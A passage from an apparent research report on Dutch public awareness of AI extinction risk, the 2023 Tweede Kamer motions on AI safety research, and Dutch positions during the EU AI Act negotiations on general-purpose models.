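The 15 per cent that Barten cited in November 2024 was thus seven months old. With samples of about 300, the rise from 12 to 15 per cent could be chance, but the rise from 24 to 34 per cent is too large for that. Barten suspects that faster progress in AI and a summer of widely reported rogue AI incidents caused the latest rise. He also warns that some participants do not take the questions seriously and that the 34 per cent means little by itself. The trend in American awareness is more informative, since the organisation has asked the same question throughout, but it does not show how awareness changed in the Netherlands.

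The Dutch rise from 11 to 19 per cent looks similar, but the British figures are a reason to be careful with it. Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, which is nearly the Observatory's question. In that survey 9 per cent named AI, compared with the Observatory's 19 per cent for a population that includes British adults.

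Some of the gap may come from timing, from how each organisation sorted the answers, or from weighting. Both organisations recruited through Prolific, but Rethink Priorities adjusted its results to match the British population by age, sex, ethnicity, region, education and vote. In 2023 a reader warned the Existential Risk Observatory about using unweighted answers from Prolific, whose American participants are more educated and more liberal than the country as a whole; 74 per cent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Education matters because people with a bachelor's degree responded more strongly in the study. If the Dutch sample was skewed in the same way, the results reflect the views of Dutch graduates more than those of Dutch voters.

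### What the question misses

Readers of the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* also pointed out that the survey counts people who know the argument about AI as unaware, even if they find it convincing, when they consider three other causes of extinction more likely. Barten agreed in principle but doubted that it made much difference, because few people have three other serious worries about extinction.

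The British results suggest that the way the question is asked may make a large difference. Nearly everyone filled in all three answers. Climate change was named by 58 per cent, nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction by 42 per cent, pandemics by 37 per cent and cosmic events such as asteroids by 25 per cent. People may not worry much about every risk they named, but they had enough answers to leave no room for AI. When the polling company YouGov offered Britons a list of possible causes in 2023, about 17 per cent chose AI or robots. Rethink Priorities suggested that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may worry about looking silly if they bring it up themselves.

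Asking for a probability avoids the limit of three. In an American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15 per cent, although the most common answer was about 1 per cent. But Barten found that many participants gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they did not see AI as an existential risk at all. He therefore prefers the open question, which is probably better for following a trend but is poor evidence that everyone who leaves AI out has yet to hear of the risk.

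### From awareness to policy

When Barten asked for donations in November 2024, he blamed low awareness for the lack of a treaty and for the failure of ordinary legislation such as SB-1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the most capable AI models. But both houses of the state legislature had passed the bill, and it failed because the governor vetoed it. His explanation also fits Dutch politics poorly, because the House adopted its first motions on AI safety research in 2023, when the only Dutch measurement of awareness was 11 per cent.

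Support for strict rules is also far more common than awareness as the Existential Risk Observatory defines it. PauseAI reports that in the Observatory's American surveys, support for a government-mandated pause rose from 56 to 66 per cent while awareness rose from 7 to 15 per cent. Most supporters therefore cannot have named AI as a likely cause of extinction, and the Observatory notes that some unaware people support a pause. Still, in December 2025 Barten thought there was unlikely to be a majority for regulation aimed specifically at extinction for the time being.

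Other polls on PauseAI's list had similar results. YouGov found that 87 per cent of Britons would back a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, and that 60 per cent favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. These percentages are not comparable with the 9 per cent who named AI unprompted, because agreeing with a safety proposal is easy and does not require any belief about extinction. The only Dutch figure on the list is the Observatory's on awareness, so a member of the House who consulted it would find British and American views on a ban or a pause but no Dutch ones.

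Even people who accept that AI could cause extinction may care more about their jobs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, November 2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children mobilised them most, and messages about existential risk mobilised them least. The paper attributes the weak response to existential risk partly to people's reluctance to think about death and to the lack of any link with their own lives. This is a problem for the Observatory, whose surveys measure whether people connect AI with extinction but not whether they would act on it.

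Talking about extinction does not seem to make people care less about other harms. University of Zurich researchers showed different accounts of AI to more than 10,000 participants, Neuroscience News reported. Participants worried more about bias and misinformation than about existential threats, and reading about future risks did not reduce their concern about present ones. This counts against Dutch and foreign critics who call the extinction argument a distraction, at least for individual readers. The finding may not apply to parliament, where members have two minutes to raise a subject and every motion on one risk takes time from another.

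How people rank their worries also depends on how a pollster asks about them. In an Australian survey on PauseAI's list, 64 per cent wanted the government to focus on catastrophic outcomes from AI, compared with 25 per cent for job losses and 5 per cent for bias. Priorities for a government are not the same as personal worries, and a campaigner could quote either result alone to support their case.

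One reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's summary of the 2023 study objected to counting frightened people as a success. Barten replied that people have a right to know and can handle the emotions. He said that learning about the subject had caused him stress but he had never regretted it, and that he knew nobody who wished they had not heard about climate change in the 1990s. Another reader suggested measuring success by asking people whether society should fund research to make AI systems safer. Dutch politicians would have learned more from the answers than from a list of extinction events, since Dekker-Abdulaziz asked the House to support something similar later that year.

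## The 2023 motions on AI safety research and AI risks

Dekker-Abdulaziz tabled her motion on AI safety research on 28 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The House adopted it unanimously on 4 April as number 986 in file 26643, its file on information technology. This formally met a demand of the Existential Risk Observatory, which had been calling for extra Dutch research on AI safety since 2022, but it is hard to find any research that resulted from the motion.

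### The text of motion 986

Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023), in *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz*, gave five reasons for her request:

1. The development of AI applications has gathered speed.
2. These applications offer many opportunities as well as challenges.
3. The WRR has warned that AI applications need to be in line with the norms and values of society ("AI alignment").
4. The applications can therefore develop best according to the principle of AI alignment, in line with "our norms and values as humans".
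5. This calls for new research, also known as AI safety research.

She then asked the government to look at how it could encourage new scientific research on AI safety, for example through NWO, the national research council, which distributes public money among researchers.

The first two reasons would fit almost any motion on AI. The third does not name a report, but she almost certainly meant the WRR's *Opgave AI* (2021). She could cite it in good faith for its wider theme of protecting public values, but it is weaker support for a research programme on alignment, which is not among its main recommendations.

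Dekker-Abdulaziz also used "AI alignment" in a broader sense than the technical one most researchers use. To her, it meant that an application fits the norms of society. A simple algorithm can violate those norms without having any goals of its own. A few minutes later, Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party described such an algorithm, a fraud detection system in Rotterdam that gave high scores to people who were single, female, on benefits and of another nationality. Under the motion, alignment research would include research on discrimination by such systems as well as research on controlling a machine more intelligent than people.

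In the fifth reason, Dekker-Abdulaziz treated alignment and safety as the same thing. Researchers usually regard alignment as one part of AI safety, alongside work such as testing models for dangerous capabilities. Dekker-Abdulaziz also assumed that "our" values are known, which Barten and Yampolskiy had questioned in TIME a month earlier.

The motion does not mention extinction, loss of control or systems more capable than people, and its strongest word for danger is "challenges". Members who rejected the extinction argument could therefore vote for it without contradicting themselves. This may have helped the motion pass, but it also means that the vote does not measure how many members took that argument seriously.

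Dekker-Abdulaziz asked the government only to look at how it could encourage research. She did not set a budget or a deadline, or ask for a letter with the results.

### Seventeen seconds in the House

She tabled the motion in a two-minute debate about algorithms and data ethics within central government. According to the transcript, the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*, she had requested the debate over her party's worries about TikTok. She thanked the state secretary for restricting the app on civil servants' phones and read out a motion on who may see the personal data that the government collects. She then said she had seventeen seconds left for her second motion and read it out without explanation. Leijten asked her a question about the first motion.

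Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation and also a member of D66, responded in two sentences. She summarised the motion as a proposal for the government to carry out a study on AI safety, and left the decision to the House. Dekker-Abdulaziz had asked the government to encourage new academic research, which a study commissioned by a ministry would not necessarily do. Nobody corrected van Huffelen or discussed what AI safety meant, what the research would cost or whether NWO was the right organisation to fund it.

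A week later members voted on ten motions from this debate, with the results listed in the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2023). Van Huffelen had left four to the House, and all four passed, three of them unanimously. She had advised against the other six, of which five failed and one passed after Leijten had rewritten it. The unanimous vote for motion 986 therefore looks less remarkable alongside the other results. The text had the government's support and cost nothing, and the two other unanimous motions were about informing citizens of the algorithms used in decisions about them and strengthening their legal position.

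### Harmful effects and a vision on generative AI

The debate on AI itself began immediately afterwards. Rajkowski tabled her motion on the harmful effects of AI, and Dekker-Abdulaziz tabled hers on a government vision. Before the vote they signed each other's motions, which changed the numbers from 997 to 1002 and from 998 to 1003 but left the requests the same.

Rajkowski had meant to talk about the benefits of AI as well as its risks. But chatbots had recently told users that they wanted to be human, and that morning *De Telegraaf* had reported the suicide of a young man in Belgium whom a chatbot had allegedly encouraged. According to the Tweede Kamer transcript, Van Weerdenburg asked whether users had steered the chatbots towards such statements. She told Rajkowski not to pretend that AI could already think autonomously, adding that it might one day, "hopefully not". Rajkowski answered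 that a chatbot's output should always fit Dutch norms and values, whatever the user asked, and that her motion was about this.

This exchange was closer to the alignment problem than anything members said about motion 986. Rajkowski wanted a system that would refuse a harmful request, such as one to write a discriminatory algorithm, however the user phrased it. Van Weerdenburg briefly considered a future in which AI acts autonomously. Neither idea appeared in the text. In *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Rajkowski en Dekker-Abdulaziz*, Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) noted that regulation was lagging and that the AI Act might take some time to arrive. Unlike motion 986, theirs set a deadline: they wanted to hear by summer 2023 about the inventory of harmful effects and the talks with organisations about reducing the risks.

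Introducing her own motion, Dekker-Abdulaziz said that the big technology companies seemed to have entered a race and that the government's 2019 AI action plan was long out of date. She mentioned fraud in education and chatbots taking over office work, but not the safety research she had asked for minutes earlier. In *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Rajkowski* (2023), the two members singled out risks within government, where they also expected new AI products to be of great value.

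Only Groep Van Haga, a small breakaway group, opposed the two motions, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023). The House rejected a third motion, for an AI coordination centre. The motion on safety research, the vaguest of the AI motions, was the only one that every group supported, including Groep Van Haga.

### Dassen's motion for an analysis by each ministry

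In September Laurens Dassen, the leader of Volt, raised AI in a much more prominent debate, the annual one in which party leaders discuss the government's plans for the coming year. In *Motie van het lid Dassen c.s*, Dassen, Van Baarle and colleagues (2023) noted that AI affects the labour market, the climate and human rights, and that its future effects were unclear. They asked for an impact analysis by each ministry, covering jobs, policymaking and the government's own way of working. The House filed the motion as 36410, no. 53. The nine signatories ranged from GroenLinks and the Party for the Animals to the farmers' party BBB and the conservative JA21.

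The Dutch IT news site Computable reported that Rutte, by then a caretaker prime minister, expected a lot of bureaucracy and asked Dassen to hold the motion until Van Huffelen presented her vision on generative AI at the end of the year. Dassen went ahead, and a large majority supported him. His request could have shown what each ministry knew about AI, including those responsible for defence and critical infrastructure. But he had asked about jobs and working methods, so a ministry could answer him in full without considering whether people might lose control of an advanced system.

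### What the government answered in January 2024

The vision appeared on 18 January 2024, still under the caretaker cabinet. Van Huffelen and the ministers of economic affairs and education summarised it in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2024). An annex, *Overzicht moties en toezeggingen*, lists the motions they considered wholly or partly answered, without distinguishing between the two.

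| Motion | Request | Vote | In the annex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26643, no. 986 | Look at how to encourage research on AI safety | Unanimous | No |
| 26643, no. 1002 | List harmful effects, talk to organisations, report by summer 2023 | All but Groep Van Haga in favour | Yes |
| 26643, no. 1003 | Integrated vision on new AI products | All but Groep Van Haga in favour | Yes |
| 36410, no. 53 | Impact analysis by each ministry | Large majority in favour | Yes |

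The annex also includes a later request by Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz to investigate whether the country needed an advisory body on AI.

Motion 1003 received the most direct answer, since it had requested the vision. For motion 1002, the ministers provided a list of risks months after the deadline. They had also consulted companies and AI developers while writing the vision, but that is not the same as asking the companies what precautions they were taking, even if the conversations covered both. Dassen received the weakest answer, because a single vision for the whole government is not an analysis by each ministry. The annex also mentions a study of generative AI by the Rathenau Instituut, which researches the social effects of technology, but that is not an analysis by each ministry either.

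The ministers began their summary of the risks with discrimination, privacy and transparency, then turned to disinformation and deepfakes, copyright, unemployment, duller work and income inequality. They were also worried about a few companies gaining too much market power, and about the energy needed to train and use the models. They used "long term" to describe effects on employment and income distribution.

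The letter does use the term "systemic risks", which elsewhere can include catastrophes. The ministers gave the disruption of vital processes as an example, and later warned that generative AI's disruptive potential could increase social and economic inequality. Their risk section does not mention extinction or loss of control, although the Bletchley Park summit had taken place less than three months before. The ministers referred readers to the full vision for a longer discussion, so the summary mainly shows which risks they thought the House should hear about first.

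They came closest to the concern behind motion 986 when they discussed foreign language models. They wrote that the Netherlands relied largely on models from outside Europe, and that this could be a risk if those models did not match European norms and values. They proposed to create a market for applications that comply with European law, and to support public and open models. This treats alignment as a question of who builds a model and under which laws. An alignment researcher would object that a European company can also build a system whose behaviour it does not understand.

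The ministers pointed to the AI Act, which would require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and monitor serious incidents. These requirements, which the EU would enforce, were the closest the letter came to a policy on frontier AI.

On 16 February 2024, the Digital Affairs committee submitted written questions about the vision. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024), the answers came on 27 June, five days before the Schoof cabinet took office. New ministers from a different coalition would be responsible for any follow-up.

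### What happened to the research motion

Ministers may have left motion 986 out of the annex because it concerned AI in general and they intended to answer it elsewhere. But on 24 May 2023, Van Huffelen had already answered questions from the debate in which Dekker-Abdulaziz tabled the motion, in a letter to the House, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023). She promised news in the third quarter about another motion from that evening, on letting expert teams inspect algorithms, but did not mention the one on safety research. The letter was mostly about supervision, so this omission is small by itself, but together with the annex it suggests that nobody in the ministry treated the motion as urgent.

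In January 2024, the ministers wrote that large investments in safe AI had already been made. They referred to the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence (ICAI), through which researchers work with companies and public bodies, but did not say how much had been invested or why the research counted as safety research. ROBUST, a ten-year programme for 17 new AI labs and 170 PhD students, had started at the beginning of 2023, before Dekker-Abdulaziz tabled her motion.

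Other funding also predated the motion. On 13 March 2023, two weeks before the motion, Van Huffelen and Adriaansens answered questions from Dekker-Abdulaziz and her party colleague Paul van Meenen. They mentioned almost €230 million for AI knowledge, innovation and talent through the investment programme AiNed, as well as 22 "ELSA labs", which study the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI and help companies apply it. The answers were published in Dekker-Abdulaziz, Van Meenen and colleagues (2023), *Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Van Meenen (beiden D66)*. Dekker-Abdulaziz therefore knew about these programmes when she wrote that new research was needed, and presumably thought they were not enough.

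Whether such spending counts as safety research depends on the definition. The ELSA labs fit the motion's broad wording well, because they study whether AI applications respect the values of the people affected. In their answers, the two ministers described the cabinet's aim as AI that is safe, transparent and respectful of fundamental rights. The campaigners had in mind research into why a capable system might pursue unintended goals or resist correction, which the ministers did not mention. The motion's broad wording made it easy to support, but also allowed the government to regard existing programmes as sufficient.

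None of these documents links an NWO call or budget to the motion. In The Hague, the subject depended on one member's request, which took seventeen seconds to read out. This compares poorly with Britain, where the prime minister had made the subject a priority and there was £100 million for safety research.

### Leijten's questions about the tech leaders' warning

None of these motions mentions existential risk. But two days after the debate, Leijten asked Van Huffelen about the worries of "hundreds of prominent tech figures". She was evidently referring to the open letter in which the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The institute also asked whether humanity should develop minds that might eventually replace it, and whether it should risk losing control of civilisation.

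Leijten put this in terms of social policy. In *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP)* (Leijten and Van Huffelen, 2023), she first asked whether the state secretary recognised the criticism that too little attention was going to the possible socially disruptive effects of AI, and then who should decide on the social issues that AI raises. "Socially disruptive" can include the end of civilisation, but most readers would think first of unemployment or discrimination. The wording also suited Leijten's record, as she had used her time in the debate to talk about biased government algorithms.

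Van Huffelen replied on 27 June, almost three months later. By then the much blunter statement on extinction risk had appeared, and the public debate had already moved past the question.

### Did campaigners prompt the motion?

The best evidence that they did is Dekker-Abdulaziz's vocabulary. She used the English terms "AI alignment" and "AI safety", which came from a small research community and the campaigners around it. Her request also resembles the inexpensive measure the Observatory had recommended in its Dutch op-eds the year before. Someone who had only followed the news about ChatGPT would have been more likely to ask for research on disinformation or education.

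But Dekker-Abdulaziz could have picked up the terms in parliament. She chaired the January committee debate on the WRR report, in which Rajkowski brought up value alignment (Tweede Kamer, 2023). This does not rule out campaigners' influence, since a campaigner may have suggested the term to Rajkowski.

Dekker-Abdulaziz also had her own interest in AI. She and Van Meenen had submitted their questions on 18 January, after reading newspaper reports about pupils using ChatGPT for homework. They asked about education, business and the labour market, and whether the 2019 action plan was still adequate. This explains why she wanted a government vision, but it explains the safety motion less well, because those subjects are not closely related to alignment research.

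The open letter is an unlikely cause. It was dated 22 March, but the press only began covering it around the 29th, and Dekker-Abdulaziz had tabled her motion early in the evening of the 28th. She could have heard of the letter in advance, although nobody mentioned it in the debate. Members had a week to read about it before the vote, but Van Huffelen had already supported the motion by then, and in that week's votes the House passed every AI motion she supported.

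She appeared on the Observatory's panel at Pakhuis de Zwijger later in the year, which shows contact with campaigners only after the vote. The organisers mentioned the motion when announcing her, and it may well have led to the invitation.

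## Dutch positions in the EU negotiations on the AI Act

Rajkowski asked the minister to press for value alignment in Europe in January 2023, seven weeks after the member states had agreed on their common position on the AI Act. The Netherlands had been negotiating since 2021, with a strong focus on fundamental rights, police use of biometrics and the burden on organisations that work with algorithms. By autumn 2023, general-purpose models had also become one of its priorities. France, Germany and Italy then tried to keep binding rules for these models out of the act, but the Dutch government still wanted them included.

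### The first assessment in 2021

The European Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, and it regulated AI according to its use. It would ban a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or asylum decisions, would have to show before release that the systems met requirements on data, human oversight and cybersecurity. Chatbots and deepfakes would need a notice that AI was involved, and companies could adopt voluntary codes of conduct for everything else. The proposal had no requirements for general-purpose AI as such, however capable.

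Foreign minister Sigrid Kaag sent the House the government's assessment (*Fiche*) on 31 May 2021, just within the six-week limit. In the full text, *Fiche 2*, the cabinet welcomed the proposal and hoped that the EU could set a global standard. It objected that the definition of AI covered classical statistics and decision trees as well as machine learning, so the act could apply to every algorithmic information system, including many that nobody regards as AI.

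The cabinet also thought the bans could be interpreted in several ways. It did not know when a public body that built a system for its own use would count as a provider, with a provider's duties. It considered real-time biometric identification in public spaces, such as facial recognition by the police, a very serious intrusion on fundamental rights, but thought a few exceptions might be necessary. These were largely the concerns of a government that used many algorithms itself and would have to comply with the act.

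### The Council position of December 2022

Most of the Dutch wishes made it into the Council's text. Adriaansens (2022), in *Geannoteerde agenda formele Telecomraad 6 december 2022*, announced on 23 November that the cabinet would support it, and credited four changes to Dutch requests:

- Regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems together with supervisors, had to produce more lessons for supervisors and legislators.
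- Public bodies had to register their use of high-risk AI in an EU database.
- People and organisations could complain to a supervisor about a breach of the act.
- Providers of high-risk systems had to include fundamental rights in their risk analysis.

The high-risk list also included systems that judge whether people are entitled to benefits. This was a sensitive subject in the Netherlands, where the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

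Adriaansens also reported on earlier motions. Leijten and Rajkowski had asked the government to argue for national supervision of algorithms, and the draft let each country appoint one or more supervisors. Stephan van Baarle of DENK had asked for concrete provisions against discrimination, and the draft now had stronger wording on finding and preventing bias in data. Members could therefore trace a motion with a specific aim to a passage in the draft, though the government may have pursued the same aim without the motion. When Leijten later asked that citizens always learn how an authority had reached a decision about them, the cabinet told her party that it had been pressing for this before the House adopted her motion.

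Ministers could also interpret a motion to suit their own position. Kauthar Bouchallikh of GroenLinks and Dekker-Abdulaziz had asked for a mandatory human rights assessment before anyone used an algorithm to evaluate people or make decisions about them. Adriaansens pointed to the risk analysis by providers. The European Parliament's proposal was closer to the motion because it required an assessment by users as well, but the cabinet criticized the proposal. It feared duplicate work and argued that users cannot judge risks that arise in a system's design or training. It proposed that users examine only the risks the provider could not have identified.

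Adriaansens and Van Huffelen (2022) reported to parliament in *Verslag formele Telecomraad 6 december 2022* that the member states had unanimously approved the Council position on 6 December. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, a week after Adriaansens wrote her letter.

### Two motions with instructions for Brussels

Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski submitted two motions with new instructions for the government during a debate on disinformation and online platforms on 6 July 2023. By then the Council, Parliament and Commission were negotiating the final text of the AI Act in the trilogue. The House adopted both motions the same day. The cabinet resigned the next day, so caretaker ministers had to carry them out.

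In the first motion, 30821 no. 185, *Motie van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Rajkowski*, Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski (2023) noted that generative AI might spread incorrect information and cite its sources wrongly, which could mislead people about what news media had published. They wanted the government to ask the Council presidency to put on the agenda mandatory watermarks for AI-generated texts and images that draw on copyrighted sources.

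Van Huffelen advised against it. According to the Tweede Kamer transcript *Desinformatie en onlineplatformen*, she said that such watermarks were not yet technically possible but could be researched. This gave reason to doubt that companies could comply with such a rule, but the two members had only asked her to raise it.

In the second motion, no. 193 (*Motie van de leden Rajkowski en Dekker-Abdulaziz*), Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) cited warnings from the intelligence services, which feared that social media recommendation algorithms encouraged radicalisation and polarisation by spreading extremist ideas, disinformation and conspiracy theories, and so threatened democracy in the long term. The two members asked the cabinet to commit itself in Europe to a ban on "disruptive" recommendation algorithms, for example through the AI Act.

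Van Huffelen initially advised against this motion too. She said that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already dealt with such risks and that it was too early to call it inadequate. Rajkowski replied that the law required supervisors to examine algorithms but did not specify what they should look for. She had turned to the AI Act because the Digital Services Act was already final, and had written "for example" in the motion so that the government could choose another route. Van Huffelen suggested that she postpone the motion until the end of the negotiations.

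The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Desinformatie en onlineplatformen* lists the same parties in favour of both motions: the VVD, D66, the ChristenUnie, GroenLinks, the PvdA, the SP, the Party for the Animals, Volt, DENK, BIJ1, the SGP, BBB and the single-member groups Den Haan, Gündoğan and Omtzigt. The CDA, the PVV, Forum for Democracy (FVD), JA21 and Groep Van Haga did not vote for them. The CDA, a coalition party, may have followed Van Huffelen's advice. It supported a milder motion on recommendation algorithms from the same debate, which Van Huffelen had left to the House.

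The government raised watermarks and recommendation algorithms in Brussels. In a letter of 6 October from the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, Adriaansens promised to mention watermarks to the Spanish presidency when they came up, and two weeks later the cabinet reported that it had done so. It also told the presidency that it supported the Parliament's plan to classify the recommendation algorithms of the very largest platforms as high-risk. Adriaansens described this as in line with the motion, but Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz had asked for a ban, and high-risk systems are legal if their providers meet the requirements. Members of Rajkowski's party still said they were pleased.

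The final act does not include these recommendation algorithms in its high-risk list, but it requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way, as far as this is technically feasible. This requirement goes further than the motion because it applies whether or not the output draws on copyrighted sources. A Dutch request to the presidency is unlikely to have decided the matter, since the other member states, the Commission and the Parliament all had a say.

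### What the Netherlands wanted for general-purpose models

The Council and the European Parliament disagreed about what to regulate. Adriaansens used the example of ChatGPT to explain the difference between a foundation model and a general-purpose system. GPT-4 is the foundation model, meaning the underlying technical model, and ChatGPT is a general-purpose system built on it.

| | Council text | Parliament text |
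|---|---|---|
| What the special rules covered | General-purpose systems that people could use for high-risk purposes | Foundation models |
| Requirements | Much like those for high-risk AI, with details to follow in separate implementing rules | Set directly in the act, including risk reduction and data management |
| Could the provider exclude high-risk use? | Yes, if it did so in good faith, and the requirements then lapsed | No |

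The difference matters for existential risk because a model that can deceive its evaluators or help someone make a bioweapon does not become safer when its provider forbids customers to use it for recruitment. But the cabinet pointed out that the Parliament's text also had a gap, since it did not regulate anyone who used an unmodified general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose.

In October 2023 the Dutch government took elements from both texts. In written answers to the Tweede Kamer on 20 October, it preferred the Council's definition because that definition described what people can do with a system, whereas one based on the technology would soon be out of date. It also thought that developers could often reduce risks more effectively in a specific system than in the underlying model. But it believed that some complex systems were risky in any context and wanted the act itself to set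 requirements for them. Its examples in the letter of 6 October were systems that help spread disinformation or write harmful code.

The Netherlands also wanted every company that built on a general-purpose system to receive essential information about it, even if the company's own product was not high-risk. It had recently joined several other member states in calling for European supervision of AI systems with a systemic impact, although it wanted national authorities to supervise most other high-risk AI.

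At a roundtable on 23 August, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had given the ministry a different view, that the risk lay mainly in how people applied AI and less in the models. AI was compared at the meeting to a hammer, which people can use for many purposes. This roundtable and one for smaller developers fulfilled the request for talks with organisations in the spring motion on harmful effects.

The PVV wanted the cabinet to side with Germany, which had circulated a paper on the subject in early September. The party thought it was far too early to restrict the technology, and complained that the cabinet had not stated the Dutch position clearly enough for it to check. The cabinet replied that the public was right to be uneasy about complex general-purpose systems and that the act should set requirements for them. The form of these requirements was still open, and the cabinet mentioned mandatory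 self-regulation through codes of conduct as one possibility, along with external audits and checks by supervisors.

### The dispute of November 2023

A compromise seemed close after the negotiating session of 24 October. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*, the Parliament dropped its plan to regulate every foundation model, and the negotiators moved towards stricter duties for the most powerful ones. Most of the companies affected would be from outside Europe. Spain presented a draft along these lines on 5 November.

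Five days later the talks stalled. Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for foundation models, as Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) recounts. Two young companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, were building such models.

On 18 November the three countries circulated a joint paper, reported in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They did not want to introduce untested norms, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the time being. Companies that broke a code would face no sanctions under the act at first, according to a Euractiv report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU*.

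Table.Media reported on 21 November that no qualified majority for statutory rules was in sight in the Council, and that the Parliament rejected the plan by France, Germany and Italy. The three countries have nearly half of the EU's population, but under the Council's voting rules they needed a fourth member state to block the act. Any other member state, including the Netherlands, could have been the fourth, so the Dutch position mattered more than one vote out of 27 suggests.

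D66 and the SP asked the Dutch cabinet where it stood. On 1 December it told the Tweede Kamer that it would not discuss other countries' positions, but that it still favoured regulating foundation models and general-purpose systems in the act. Its reason was that such models can carry inherent risks, which the law should address through proportionate obligations for their providers. It wanted:

- clear definitions that would last;
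- transparency requirements for all foundation models, so that other developers could build on them safely;
- preferably a duty to analyse and reduce risks, at least for providers of larger and more complex models that could cause "systemic risks", including risks to public safety and human rights;
- strong European supervision.

In December the cabinet answered that codes of practice were not enough by themselves. It said companies could use a code to work out what a legal requirement meant in practice, provided that a strong mechanism enforced it. This was considerably firmer than its position in October, when it had still listed mandatory self-regulation as an option. The answer came nine days after the PVV, which had wanted to follow Germany, won the general election. The PVV had put no questions to the cabinet in this round.

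Negotiators in Brussels reached a political agreement a week later. The final act is close to the Dutch list. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and inform companies that build on them, with exceptions for some open models. If a model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Providers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply, and the European Commission enforces the rules through its AI Office. The act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, but it does not require a pause above that threshold. The threshold is less than half the level at which the Existential Risk Observatory wanted to stop training altogether.

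The Dutch government kept to a position that three much larger countries opposed, and it got much of what it wanted, though not necessarily because of its own efforts. Adriaansens had warned in October that one member state had limited direct influence in the trilogue, because the presidency negotiated for all of them. Stricter duties for the most powerful models were already under discussion before the cabinet set out its December list, and the Parliament insisted on binding rules.

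### Extreme risk in The Hague and in Brussels

In the same period the House discussed AI safety several times, but its instructions for Brussels were about other subjects.

| Date | In the House | In the EU negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2022 | – | Member states adopt the Council position, with Dutch support |
| 25 January 2023 | Rajkowski asks the minister to press for value alignment in Europe | The Council position is already fixed |
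| 4 April 2023 | Members adopt the motion on AI safety research, which sets no aim for Brussels | – |
| 6 July 2023 | Members adopt motions on watermarks and recommendation algorithms | The government later raises both with the Spanish presidency |
| 6–20 October 2023 | The PVV asks the cabinet to oppose restrictions on foundation models | The government wants requirements for complex systems, citing disinformation and harmful code |
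| 27 November–1 December 2023 | D66 and the SP ask about the dispute over foundation models | The government wants binding duties for models that could endanger public safety or human rights |

In a committee debate in January, Rajkowski made the request that came closest to an instruction on alignment for the negotiations. She and Dekker-Abdulaziz could have turned it into a motion in July, but they chose watermarks and social media, which were more familiar and easier for ministers to raise in an EU meeting. A request to "press for alignment" would have needed a proposed article or at least a clear aim, and neither member had formulated one.

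The ministers went further on powerful models than any of these motions required. Their 2023 position would have given some protection against catastrophic failures, because "public safety" is broad enough to include them. But the specific dangers they named in October were disinformation and harmful code, and they did not explain what a systemic risk to public safety might be.

The ministers said they wanted requirements because the public was uneasy about complex systems. Campaigning may have influenced them indirectly if the op-eds and public statements on extinction risk added to that unease. ChatGPT itself also added to it, probably far more than the campaigning did. The cabinet had already set out its position on 6 October, before the Observatory met with policymakers in The Hague, so that meeting did not prompt it.

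The final EU text came closer to Rajkowski's original concern. Its preamble lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the possible risks of general-purpose models, and credits international approaches with drawing attention to these risks. It is therefore hard to credit the House, which had adopted no motion asking ministers to raise alignment in Brussels.

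### The vote on a pause in 2025

Once the act was final, attention shifted to how the EU would enforce it. The cabinet sent members an assessment it had promised earlier of the European AI Office's tasks, along with its answers to parliamentary questions of 8 May 2024 (Tweede Kamer, 2024). The questions were about two other plans, for supporting start-ups in trustworthy AI and for AI supercomputers.

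By 2025, members of the House were debating whether companies and public bodies should have to comply with the act on schedule. In a two-minute debate on 2 September about the 6 June Telecom Council, Valize of the PVV tabled a motion (21501-33, no. 1146) asking the government to argue for a temporary pause in implementing some of the act's obligations.

The House rejected the motion a week later. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Formele Telecomraad d.d. 6 juni 2025* (2025) records that the PVV, the VVD, BBB, JA21 and FVD voted in favour. The other parties, including GroenLinks-PvdA, NSC, D66, the CDA and Volt, voted against. The five parties in favour had won 72 seats at the 2023 election, four short of a majority.

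The VVD's vote marked a change in its position. In October 2023 its members had told the cabinet that the negotiators should not delay the act unnecessarily, although they already worried that the volume of rules would discourage small and new companies. Two years later the party supported slowing down because of that worry. The House refused the request even though the VVD and BBB, the only parties left in the caretaker cabinet, both supported it.

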